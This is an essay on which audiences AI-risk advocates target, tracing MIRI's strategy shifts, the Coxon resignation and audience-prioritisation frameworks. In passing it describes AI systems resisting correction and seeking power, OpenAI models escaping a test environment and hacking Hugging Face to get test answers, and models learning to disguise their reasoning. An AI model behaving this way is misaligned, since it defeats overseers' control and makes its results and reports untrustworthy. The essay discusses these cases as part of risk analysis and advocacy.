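# Whom to warn about AI: choosing audiences for AI-risk advocacy

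## What does choosing an audience for warnings about AI involve?

AI-risk advocacy is the organised attempt to persuade people that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and that someone should act to prevent it. Its gravest warnings concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Advocates have little time and limited credibility, so they must choose whom to address. A standard way to analyse communication is to ask who says what, through which channel, to whom and with what effect. Choosing an audience answers the "to whom" question, though in practice it is hard to separate from the question of who speaks.

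### The argument, and who accepts it

The argument for existential risk starts with companies trying to build AI systems that can carry out long plans and outperform people at most cognitive work. They have a strong financial reason to continue. Developers train these systems instead of writing their goals in directly, and training can produce a goal the developers never intended. *Loss of control*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a program that learned to chase a coin it had always seen along the route of a video-game race, and so sometimes lost the race. Money, computing power and protection from shutdown help with almost any long-term goal, so a capable system whose goals differ from its developers' may try to acquire these resources and protections and resist correction. Enough such systems, or a single one that is capable enough, could permanently take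 control from humanity. People might deploy them anyway because they wrongly think them safe or fear that a rival will do it first.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the argument's step about power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power at catastrophic cost to everyone else. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he cares about other things too, so he would not rob a bank. He thinks the usual defences of the argument show only that power would be useful to an agent, then rely on the stronger claim that the agent will pursue it even at catastrophic cost to others. However, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that objections of this kind mostly identify a lack of support for the claim about power-seeking and do not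 show that it is false.

The evidence from existing systems is also mixed. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment during internal testing and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. But 80,000 Hours, which considers the argument strong but not decisive, reports no substantial evidence so far of AI systems that hold coherent, open-ended goals or systematically try to undermine human control.

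Expert estimates therefore differ greatly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument as a series of premises in 2021. Researchers he asked to review it put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at anywhere from 0.00002% to more than 77%. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, views on the likelihood of losing control also vary widely in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. It does seem "hard to be extremely confident" in either direction, as the researcher Rose Hadshar wrote in her 2023 review of the evidence, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

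Whether the argument is true is a separate question from who accepts it. People may accept it because someone they admire does, or reject it because the speaker annoyed them. An advocate who finds that one group is easier to persuade than another learns where effort will be most effective, but has no new reason to think the warning is correct. However, when people who understand the technology examine the argument closely, their judgment is some evidence of whether it is true, which is one reason advocates want AI researchers on their side.

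### Audience, messenger and decision-maker

Choosing an audience involves distinguishing three roles that are easily confused. The target audience is the group an advocate tries to persuade. The messenger is the person who presents the argument to that audience. A decision-maker is someone who can directly change how companies build AI or how governments regulate it, such as a company executive or a legislator. The target audience need not make the final decision. Advocates often rely on two-step influence, which means persuading one group so that it will persuade or pressure another. Communication researchers have studied a similar idea since the 1940s, when they proposed that mass media reach most people indirectly, through acquaintances whose opinions they trust.

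Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, one of the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, shows how a warning can pass from one audience to the next. At school Coxon came across *Superintelligence*, a book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a rogue AI could threaten human existence. The book "planted a seed", according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026). He later did research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving, and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The next day Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont pointed to the alarm of "the very people building this technology" and promised legislation.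 Two weeks later Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

In that chain, Coxon was first part of Bostrom's audience and later a messenger. Sanders was part of Coxon's audience and also a decision-maker, though a weak one, because a single senator can introduce a bill but cannot pass it alone. Julie Menin, the speaker of a smaller legislature, New York City's council, then asked Coxon to testify on 5 October while the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

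The causes were probably less tidy than this sequence suggests. Sanders had already called for AI safeguards and regulation, so Coxon may have given him an occasion and a good line more than a new conviction. The other link is also open to doubt. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that his breaking point was the pressure to win combined with models that were getting harder to monitor. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel instead calls him a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the industry with his views already formed and went public with the help of an organised network (Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*; AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Both accounts can be partly right if the pressure and the monitoring problems led Coxon to act on a belief he already held. But if Goertzel has the order of events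 right, the case shows that a book influenced a teenager who later took a job in AI, not that anyone persuaded a working AI researcher.

The message can also fail at each added link. Coxon, who gave Sanders his line, did not persuade a senior Democrat on a House committee. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) quotes the lawmaker as saying of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and reports the lawmaker's view that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

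### The main audiences

Advocates mostly choose among five groups:

- **AI researchers**, in universities and in companies, who decide what to study and can lend their names to a warning or withhold them.
- **Staff and executives of frontier AI companies.** Staff can object, refuse work or leave. Executives set the pace of training and release, within what investors and rivals allow.
- **Prominent technologists outside those companies**: researchers, founders and executives whose work in computing gives them public standing on AI, but who do not run a company that trains the most capable models.
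- **Lawmakers and their advisers.** The advisers matter because many lawmakers do not intend to master the subject. The Democrat who thought Coxon wrong still favoured a special committee on AI, on the ground that it could "do that work for me".
- **The public**, whose members vote, buy products, protest, and affect which positions a politician thinks it safe to hold. Researchers often divide the public into audience segments, groups of people who share attitudes.

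These groups overlap, and their membership changes. A company researcher belongs to two of them, and Coxon left one when he resigned.

The people who developed AI and the people who have voiced concern about it overlap a good deal, but not completely. Geoffrey Hinton belongs to both groups. His research helped lay the foundations of modern neural networks, and he signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer and campaigner, also signed it but has not built AI. Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build general AI, and he treats the alarm around Coxon as ridiculous, though he grants that Coxon's own fear seems heartfelt. President Donald Trump belongs to neither group. According to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas,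 2026), he has largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering.

The advocate's task differs between the two groups. The people who developed AI include Goertzel as well as Hinton, so an advocate who approaches them has some minds to change. The people who have voiced concern include Hinton and McKibben, who already agree that the risk deserves attention, and the open question is what more they might do about it. Some people who have voiced concern are still building AI. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed the same statement while running OpenAI and Anthropic, and both still run those companies.

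### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Advocates can compare audiences with three tests borrowed from charitable grantmaking. Scale is what an audience has the power to change. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into reaching it. Tractability is how far communication can influence it.

The tests began as a way to compare whole problems, such as malaria and factory farming. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives them definitions that multiply together. Scale there is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability, under the name "solvability", is the fraction of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many people or dollars the problem already has, because one more person adds a larger proportion to a small effort than to a big one. In symbols:

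good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The middle quantities cancel, leaving what the advocate wants to know. The factors can differ between problems by a thousand times or more, so 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much and scores are added instead of multiplied.

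The calculation used to compare problems can also compare audiences. In an example with invented numbers, winning over all of audience A would do 100 units of good, but 200 people already work on it, and doubling their number would achieve only 2% of that good. One more person would then add about 100 × 0.02 ÷ 200, or 0.01 units. Winning over all of audience B would do only 30 units of good, but just 50 people work on it, and doubling their number would achieve 10% of that good. One more person would add about 30 × 0.10 ÷ 50, or 0.06 units. An extra person would therefore do six times as much good working on audience B, although an advocate who considered only power would choose audience A.

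Some of the framework's known weaknesses get worse when it is used to compare audiences instead of problems. Narrow targets almost always look better than broad ones. "Combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health", and "the three senators who are wavering" looks more promising than "the public", so the comparison is fair only between groups defined with similar precision. Neglect is a good sign only when others have ignored a group for bad reasons, and an audience may get little attention because everyone who tried to persuade it failed. Scale is also hard to assess when one audience influences another. If the public matters because it presses lawmakers, part of its scale is the lawmakers' scale, and an advocate who credits both groups in full counts the effect of the same law twice.

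80,000 Hours add a fourth consideration, personal fit, which may matter more when choosing an audience than when choosing a problem. A senator's staff will respond differently to a former company researcher than to a constituency organiser, however senators score on average as an audience.

### Belief, salience and action

"Moving" an audience can mean changing at least three things: belief, salience or action. Belief is what people think is true, such as how probable a catastrophe is, and a survey can measure it by asking them to estimate the risk of extinction. Salience is how important they consider an issue compared with others, and it can rise without their opinion of the issue changing. A survey can measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem. Action is what people do, such as resign, sign, vote, fund or legislate, and can be measured by counting votes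 or resignations. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others, so receptivity, the likelihood that a group will change on hearing an argument, needs to be measured separately for belief and for action.

Salience, belief and action can diverge widely, as they did in Congress in the week of Coxon's resignation. Within three days, dozens of members, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, as Solender reported, and one Republican wanted a special session on AI. The issue had become much more salient, at least to those members. But their calls are little evidence that beliefs had changed, since some of the loudest members, such as Representative Ted Lieu, who was already promoting a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, had held their views for some time. Action lagged well behind. The House had four working days left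 before the November election, its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as pressing, and the only related bill they planned to bring to the floor dealt narrowly with data centres.

People can also change what they do without changing what they believe. The Democrat who rejected Coxon's prediction still backed the special committee. People who share a belief may also act differently. Coxon had just left Anthropic, while Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who publicly agreed with him that AI could cause human extinction, still worked there as researchers.

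## Whom have AI-risk advocates tried to reach, and why did their choices change?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has warned about AI for more than twenty years. It has published much of its reasoning about whom to warn, and has changed its mind several times. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first it gave no warnings, because it wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, according to a strategy update published under a new chief executive (MIRI, 2024). Around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match the ones its developers intend.

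### From recruits to researchers

Between about 2006 and 2012 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, mainly built communities of people who cared about existential risk or wanted to reason better. Yudkowsky had already tried appealing to people directly about AI, with poor results. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said in *MIRI strategy*, a 2013 online debate, that these appeals drew people interested in future technology whose responses to basic arguments about AI were close to random. Yudkowsky then wrote a long series of essays on reasoning and a Harry Potter novel on the same theme. These attracted readers who wanted to think better, and MIRI judged such readers much more likely to do something useful once it raised the subject of AI. MIRI was choosing people for how they thought, with little regard to their jobs or power, which made sense because it needed colleagues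 more than allies.

A reader had started that debate by asking why MIRI had no good pamphlet or video for ordinary people. The reader had persuaded intelligent non-specialists to take the risk seriously in under an hour. Muehlhauser guessed that a charity that digs wells in Africa might need to hand out 1,000 pamphlets to find five people whom they would push to useful action, and that MIRI might need to hand out 100,000. MIRI had tried a four-page pamphlet once, and it "accomplished nothing". The reader pointed out that one failed pamphlet is weak evidence about pamphlets in general.

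In April 2013, after three months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach, which had been a major part of its work. It would concentrate on mathematical research into "Friendly AI", its name at the time for AI that is safe by design. It had already moved its training in reasoning to a separate organisation and handed its conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University.

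Some of MIRI's sympathizers doubted its new plan. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss it. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Anthropic's future head, Dario Amodei, whom MIRI (2014) lists as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI was targeting the right people. In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky replies that MIRI was gathering people to do research rather than to influence others, so it had in effect given up on two-step influence. He had little hope of approaching a dangerous AI project in 30 years with results that would make it safe, because he thought developers had to design for safety from the beginning. Muehlhauser's further reasons were that technical work attracted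 abler people than strategy did and got a better hearing from academics, and that other groups had taken over the community building.

Steinhardt saw a trade-off between research and outreach. He argued that the more technical work safety researchers do, the later in a system's development someone can add safety measures. Building safety in from the start needs the least technical work but much more outreach, presumably because developers have to accept the case for it before they begin. If he was right, MIRI's plan was awkward, because it insisted on safety from the start while cutting the outreach that would persuade other developers to provide it. The plan made sense only if MIRI, or a project that already shared its concern, was going to build the AI.

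Steinhardt returned to the question of audience in January 2014, in a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) published in summary. Muehlhauser thought "inferential distance" was blocking his outreach to AI researchers, who had to follow too many steps of argument before his conclusion could seem reasonable. Steinhardt thought cultural distance and communication distance were perhaps the bigger problem. MIRI sounded alien to academics, and some of the first claims he saw on its website were ones he disagreed with. He would start with the harm that badly engineered software already does, add that people rely on autonomous systems more each year, and then offer researchers a well-defined next problem, such as turning a vague wish about a system's behaviour into a formal specification. Researchers could work on such a problem without first believing in self-improving superintelligence.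 Steinhardt himself rejected several of MIRI's views but still considered the safety problem really important.

Muehlhauser saw the appeal of this approach but also a drawback. He had learned from MIRI's workshops that researchers who treated its problems as interesting puzzles could work all day on something close to what MIRI cared about and produce nothing useful to it. The best contributions came from people who kept asking how an AI would use the result. A message that more researchers accept may therefore lead to less of the work the advocate wants.

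The two men also disagreed about why researchers were unmoved. Muehlhauser said that most had never studied the issue. A researcher would tell him that AI was 300 years away, then admit, when asked how the growing number of researchers affected that estimate, to never having thought about it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had a similar impression three years earlier, reporting in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem. Steinhardt found the researchers' attitude more reasonable. He said that people had a poor record of predicting distant technology, and that an academic with a hard problem to solve would work on it whether AI was 30 or 100 years away.

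In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI decided to cut its public outreach further and leave most of it to others, including research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

### Tell no one, tell the builders, or tell everyone

Other advocates wondered whether anyone should do outreach at all. In an online discussion in the late 2010s, one participant set out three options: work in secret, tell only the people close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or tell everyone.

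The case for secrecy was that publicity could start an arms race. Anyone who believes that AI could be catastrophic must also believe that it will be powerful, and governments convinced of its power might spend heavily to build it first. No large government programme was competing for AI talent at the time, but publicity could change that. Another participant wondered whether it might be best for the subject to remain a laughing stock among world leaders until researchers had solved alignment. The main reply was that far more people cared about AI for ordinary reasons than about its risks, so warnings would add little to the general excitement.

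By telling only the builders, advocates could hope to reach the people who mattered without alerting governments, but the builders might not be persuaded. One participant in the same discussion, who claimed to be an AI researcher, had read the arguments, including Bostrom's book, and found them unconvincing. This person said advocates should stop producing "more verbiage" and show working code for an AI that someone could have built by accident and that could cause a cataclysm. When someone pointed to an OpenAI demonstration of a game-playing program that chased points instead of finishing its race, the participant was unimpressed, arguing that engineers already manage faulty software through testing, insurance and liability law. The account was anonymous, so nobody could check the claim of expertise, but more information of the same kind would not have answered the objection.

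Telling everyone would also reach the people building AI, but it was the least popular option. In *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Zach Freitas-Groff reported that most people working on AI safety thought only research was useful for the moment and that even outreach to elites should wait. When he asked why, one answer was that nobody yet knew how to make AI safe, so there was little to ask a government for. Another was that regulation might restrain conscientious developers and leave AI development to careless ones, much as industries move to countries with lighter rules. A third was that nearly all the problems lay in the future, so campaigning about AI in 2017 was like campaigning about climate change in 1900.

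Freitas-Groff was only partly persuaded. He thought governments could already encourage the main developers to coordinate, and that institutions set up early might be useful later. He also doubted that a careful, friendly approach to the public would polarise it.

Some of these objections are now out of date. The comparison with 1900 no longer works now that OpenAI's models have hacked Hugging Face. Advocates took longer to answer the objection that they had no policies to request. When ChatGPT and its successors aroused public interest in 2023, the best-known demand was a six-month pause in training the largest models, and one critic took that as proof that advocates had political will behind them but no good proposals. By July 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French AI-safety think tank, could argue the reverse in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, because companies and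 governments were neglecting well-known good practices. At least one reader doubted that those practices were good enough, and the CeSIA head concedes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Advocates can now suggest several measures for legislators to vote for, though they still can't say how to solve the whole problem.

Bad regulation is as much a worry now as it was in 2017. A later post, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, argues that legislators can easily regulate AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, and that this may make it harder to pass rules that would prevent extinction. The head of CeSIA replies that AI policy is already partisan and the rules are already flawed, so silence no longer protects anything. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes to keep AI out of politics, but it does not show that the next law will be good.

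Supporters of the arms-race objection mostly feared governments, but the clearest case of a warning that backfired involves technologists. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), an article in the online AI publication Transformer. The middle option of telling only people close to building AGI could have had the same effect. Secrecy is no longer possible anyway, because the companies advertise the power of their own products.

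The rest of the objection concerns what governments do once they believe the warning. Vice-President J.D. Vance had already read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development going wrong, when an interviewer asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He was paying attention to the risk but still reasoned about it as a race. He had worried about China before, however, so he may not have got that idea from the scenario.

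### MIRI turns to governments

In 2017 MIRI began several engineering-heavy alignment projects. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this push had "largely failed". The institute spent the next two years looking for other plans. It wrote up its very gloomy views, and until 2023 it still had more hope of a technical solution than of an international agreement to stop.

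MIRI's update gives several reasons for the change. GPT-4 was more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which left less time for research. Ordinary people and policymakers were also more receptive than MIRI had expected. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, seemed pivotal to MIRI, as did the *Statement on AI Risk*. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum that year by asking attendees for their probability of doom. MIRI still considered success through policy very unlikely, but it thought its other plans were worse.

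In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it would now mainly address policymakers and their staff, because they can enact the worldwide halt to frontier AI development that it wants (MIRI 2024). Some policymakers lack the background to judge MIRI's claims, so it also wants to reach the people they ask for advice, particularly those with national security experience who are used to thinking carefully about risk. Finally, it wants to reach the general public, because elected politicians like to please voters.

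MIRI would love to reach AI experts whose credentials impress officials, but it does not expect to convince a large majority of them and does not think it has to. An official who takes advice from a few people does not need a whole profession to agree. MIRI does not fully explain its pessimism, which probably comes from two decades of trying. It nevertheless calls technical people its biggest advocates, the most likely to convince others and the hardest for a charismatic opponent to win back. It also wants them to judge its arguments, because it thinks only a technical audience can hold it to a high standard.

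MIRI's tone changed along with its audience. Ten years earlier, Steinhardt had advised it to start with what its listeners already accepted, but it now decided to say outright that superintelligence would kill everyone. It argued that many other organisations already offered a diluted version of this warning, which would persuade nobody to shut down an industry. Each approach may suit its purpose. A researcher can do useful work on software safety without believing that AI will cause extinction, but a government has little reason to halt frontier AI unless it believes something close to that.

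Some readers thought the message would damage MIRI's reputation. One put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80%. This reader complained that MIRI rarely made predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. Another feared that if alignment appeared to go well for a few years, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings.

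MIRI staff member Lisa Thiergart also dissented, wanting to address companies and scientists more than the public. In a note to the January 2024 update, she argued for technical evidence aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

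### Which audience comes first?

In February 2025, *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* opposed Thiergart's priorities, arguing that specialists were already as persuaded as they would ever be. It draws on research that separates persuasion, which tries to change what people believe, from framing, which changes how much weight they give to beliefs they already hold. Persuasion reportedly works badly on people who know a subject well, and a failed attempt makes the next one harder because the listener has learned more about the subject. According to the post, machine-learning researchers, the people running the American government and the enthusiasts who argue about AI online had already heard the arguments and taken sides, but most of the public still thought AI was a chatbot that programmers had written line by line. The post therefore recommends that advocates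 inform the public and let it press the politicians.

The first person to reply disagreed about researchers, saying that they changed their views all the time. Existing demonstrations of misbehaving AI, the reply argued, differed in several ways from the feared catastrophe, so a sceptic could reasonably dismiss them and still be persuaded by a better one. The post offers no data on researchers to counter this, only its author's impression. The post also dismissed lower-level politicians as useless to talk to, a judgment that now looks mistaken. By July 2026, according to *The current bottleneck*, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

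Soares, now MIRI's president, was more optimistic about elites. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky and sent it out for endorsements before publication. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) reports that they approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Others who responded well included the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church. Soares concluded that people are ready to hear about the danger from anyone who describes it plainly and without embarrassment. He recalls a dinner where guests were being careful around an elected official and went no further than suggesting that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official then said he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity.

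The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a particular set of people. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment on the book, as did most elected officials, and the members of Congress who praised it in private would not do so publicly. Emails to famous strangers got few answers. Soares also had no milder book to compare it with, so bluntness may have helped, or the readers may already have been worried. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey of 111 national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, gives the second explanation some support. In it, 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. One respondent still expected safety to remain secondary to rapid deployment. The advisers MIRI hoped to reach may need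 less convincing than it supposed and more help acting on their views.

A dispute over a California bill, SB 1047, shows how hard it is to learn from such cases. The bill would essentially have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger measures. They did not, the legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because asking for annual paperwork makes talk of extinction look insincere. He admits that each of them found support for what they already believed.

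The CeSIA head agrees with Soares that advocates censor themselves, but thinks the larger problem is that they rarely meet policymakers at all. *The current bottleneck* treats the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world, and the advisers, officials and journalists around them, as the audience that matters. Advisers matter because a president is hard to reach and roughly reflects their views, and officials matter because a law's effect depends on the office that enforces it. The CeSIA head estimates that most of this group have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and in 2023 senior European Commission officials held 84 meetings on AI with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. A single meeting would achieve almost nothing, since people change their minds when several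 independent sources repeat the same point.

The February 2025 post describes policymakers as immovable, while the July 2026 post describes them as uninformed. The count of members of Congress supports the second view, as does the CeSIA head's experience that at least a third of the policymakers met at international forums did not even know that serious people were worried. That is one person's impression, though, and it comes from someone whose organisation offers the remedy, as the post openly says. The post's most striking statistic is that exactly one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI used the word "takeover". This is weak evidence of what policymakers know, because the submissions came mostly from organisations hoping to influence them, and the post itself describes some organisations that worry about catastrophe but leave it out of their public documents.

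Many leaders of the field have moved the same way. They were asked before a February 2026 summit which kinds of work most needed more resources, and they put advocacy, policy and governance at the top. Only 15% chose technical safety research. The organisers had invited people who already worked on existential risk, so the result reflects a change of view among insiders.

### A wider coalition

Other advocates want to reach beyond officials to people who care about AI for different reasons. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to oppose the AI race. Transformer put the crowd at somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly white men, and argued that a warning about superintelligence alone would never draw a large crowd. Many more people worry about their jobs, their children, surveillance or the data centre next to the school. Alex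 McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks the AI-safety movement can match the industry's money only by allying with such people. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a non-profit called GuardRail Now, cares most about extinction but believes that advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination".

One practical result is the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that trains people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram to talk about AI risk. Its co-founder, Akshyae Singh, says his parents can follow the argument when someone explains it in ordinary language. CeSIA had earlier taken a similar approach with nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos passed 3.5 million views in a month. That is a large audience for the subject, but view counts don't measure what viewers believed or did afterwards.

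The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He thinks AI safety has two main assets, the credibility of its experts and a vague public preference for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both. He also expects the other causes to displace extinction risk in any resulting law, because a demand that attracts supporters, such as a ban on new data centres, does not necessarily make good policy. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the people who take part will shape the law.

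Experience gives Leicht's worries some support. An organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, at first believed that people who joined for any reason would eventually accept the extinction argument, but gave up that belief after about a year there. Sherman lasted little more than two weeks as director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, which parted ways with him after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer draws the opposite lesson, that angry people need an organised and peaceful outlet, and notes that decades of climate campaigning have not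 led to the attacks on oil executives one might have expected. One attack is not enough evidence to show which interpretation is right.

The same article says that Yudkowsky, Soares and their circle had treated the public as a distraction for decades. This is a little unfair, because outreach was a major part of MIRI's work until 2013. Its recent campaign is partly a return to an audience it had given up.

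### Rating the audiences

In August 2026 a writer on AI-safety communications applied the tests of scale, neglectedness and tractability to three of these audiences, having looked for a rigorous comparison and found none. The ratings were these:

| Audience | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | High, but it acts mainly through policymakers | High | Uncertain: easy to inform, but the effect on outcomes is unclear |
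| Policymakers and regulators | High and direct | Medium | Medium to high for those with access |
| Technical and executive staff at frontier AI companies | Very high per person | Low for the size of the group | Low through information |

The writer says all of this is a matter of judgement and asks readers to focus more on the reasoning than on the labels. The writer tentatively concludes that the public is the most neglected of the three audiences and probably the most underrated, and that advocates should be wary of making company staff their main target.

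How highly the public rates as an audience depends on whether public attitudes shift policy, which political scientists dispute. Message tests show that some arguments shift attitudes more than others, but Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that economic elites dominate American policy. Paul Burstein found that opinion does matter, and matters more when an issue is salient. The writer also argues that the public is neglected, noting that spending on AI safety is less than a tenth of a percent of global investment in AI, which was around $250 billion in 2024. That proves safety work is small, but not that the public gets a smaller share of it than other audiences do. To find out, the writer suggests counting who spends how much on each audience.

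The ratings of company staff have a different fault. They partly mark staff down twice for the same thing. Staff score low on neglectedness because each person in this small group receives a great deal of effort, but neglectedness depends on total effort. Effort per person affects tractability instead, because someone who has heard an argument fifty times is unlikely to be moved by hearing it again, and staff score low on tractability too. The writer also counts the companies' own safety teams as effort already spent on this audience, although much of those teams' work is research.

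Tractability gets a low score because the writer believes that people at the companies already know the arguments, but competition and commercial pressure stop them from acting. The writer heard this from someone else and offers no survey of staff. That would have been a poor description of AI researchers in 2011 or 2014, when Tallinn and Muehlhauser kept meeting people who had never considered the risks.

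It fits today's companies better. Their leaders have signed a statement about the risk, so they can hardly be ignorant of it. The companies' practices are also some evidence. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates their risk management, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice already in use in the industry would score 59%, so even Anthropic lacks practices that other companies already know how to carry out. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI-safety group Redwood Research, now thinks that about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the danger of misaligned AI. But he has sharply lowered his estimate of how many of these measures the companies have the time or will to adopt.

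There are other explanations besides ignorance and incentives. The 41 points between 59% and a perfect score are for measures that no company takes, and some of those may be hard or unproven. Some failures come from carelessness. Anthropic, for example, repeatedly and accidentally trained its models in a way that can teach them to disguise their written reasoning. People can also know an argument and think it is wrong. In the 2013 debate over pamphlets, one AGI researcher told MIRI that people in the field were paying attention but were not convinced enough to change what they did. An advocate would have to answer that position with better evidence.

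Incentives and beliefs are also hard to separate. When Muehlhauser wondered in 2014 why so many scientists seemed confident that advanced AI would be easy to make safe, Steinhardt suggested that people do not want to think their own work could do harm. If that is right, commercial pressure acts partly by making the argument seem weaker than it is. The August ratings put chief executives and engineers in one row, but the pressure on them may not be equal. A chief executive who slows down may lose the company's lead to a rival, whereas an engineer who resigns loses a salary but can probably find another job.

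If incentives are the main obstacle, advocates should spend less time explaining the risk to companies and more time changing those incentives. A law that binds every company would do that, and so might pressure from customers, investors or employees. The protesters outside Anthropic took this approach when they asked chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did. If competition were an executive's only reason not to pause, he would lose little by agreeing, so a refusal would suggest that he doubts the danger, distrusts his rivals' promises or has other reasons to continue.

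## Which members of the public are most open to arguments about technology risk?

If outside pressure could change the companies' incentives, advocates need to know which members of the public will listen. "Open to arguments" can mean people who already worry about a technology, whom advocates can immediately ask to act, or people who have given it little thought but would change their minds on hearing a good case. A single poll can identify the first group, but identifying the second requires comparing the same people before and after they hear the argument, or comparing a randomly chosen group that hears it with one that does not. Most of the evidence comes from single polls, so researchers know much more about who is already worried than about who can be persuaded.

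### Dread, unfamiliarity and values

Psychologists have studied public perceptions of technological risk since the 1970s. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people (members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses) to rate 30 activities and technologies, including motor vehicles, vaccination and nuclear power. Participants scored each on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and how well scientists understand it. Many of the scores were correlated, and two underlying factors accounted for most of the differences. The first, which Slovic later called dread, is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they harm. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood.

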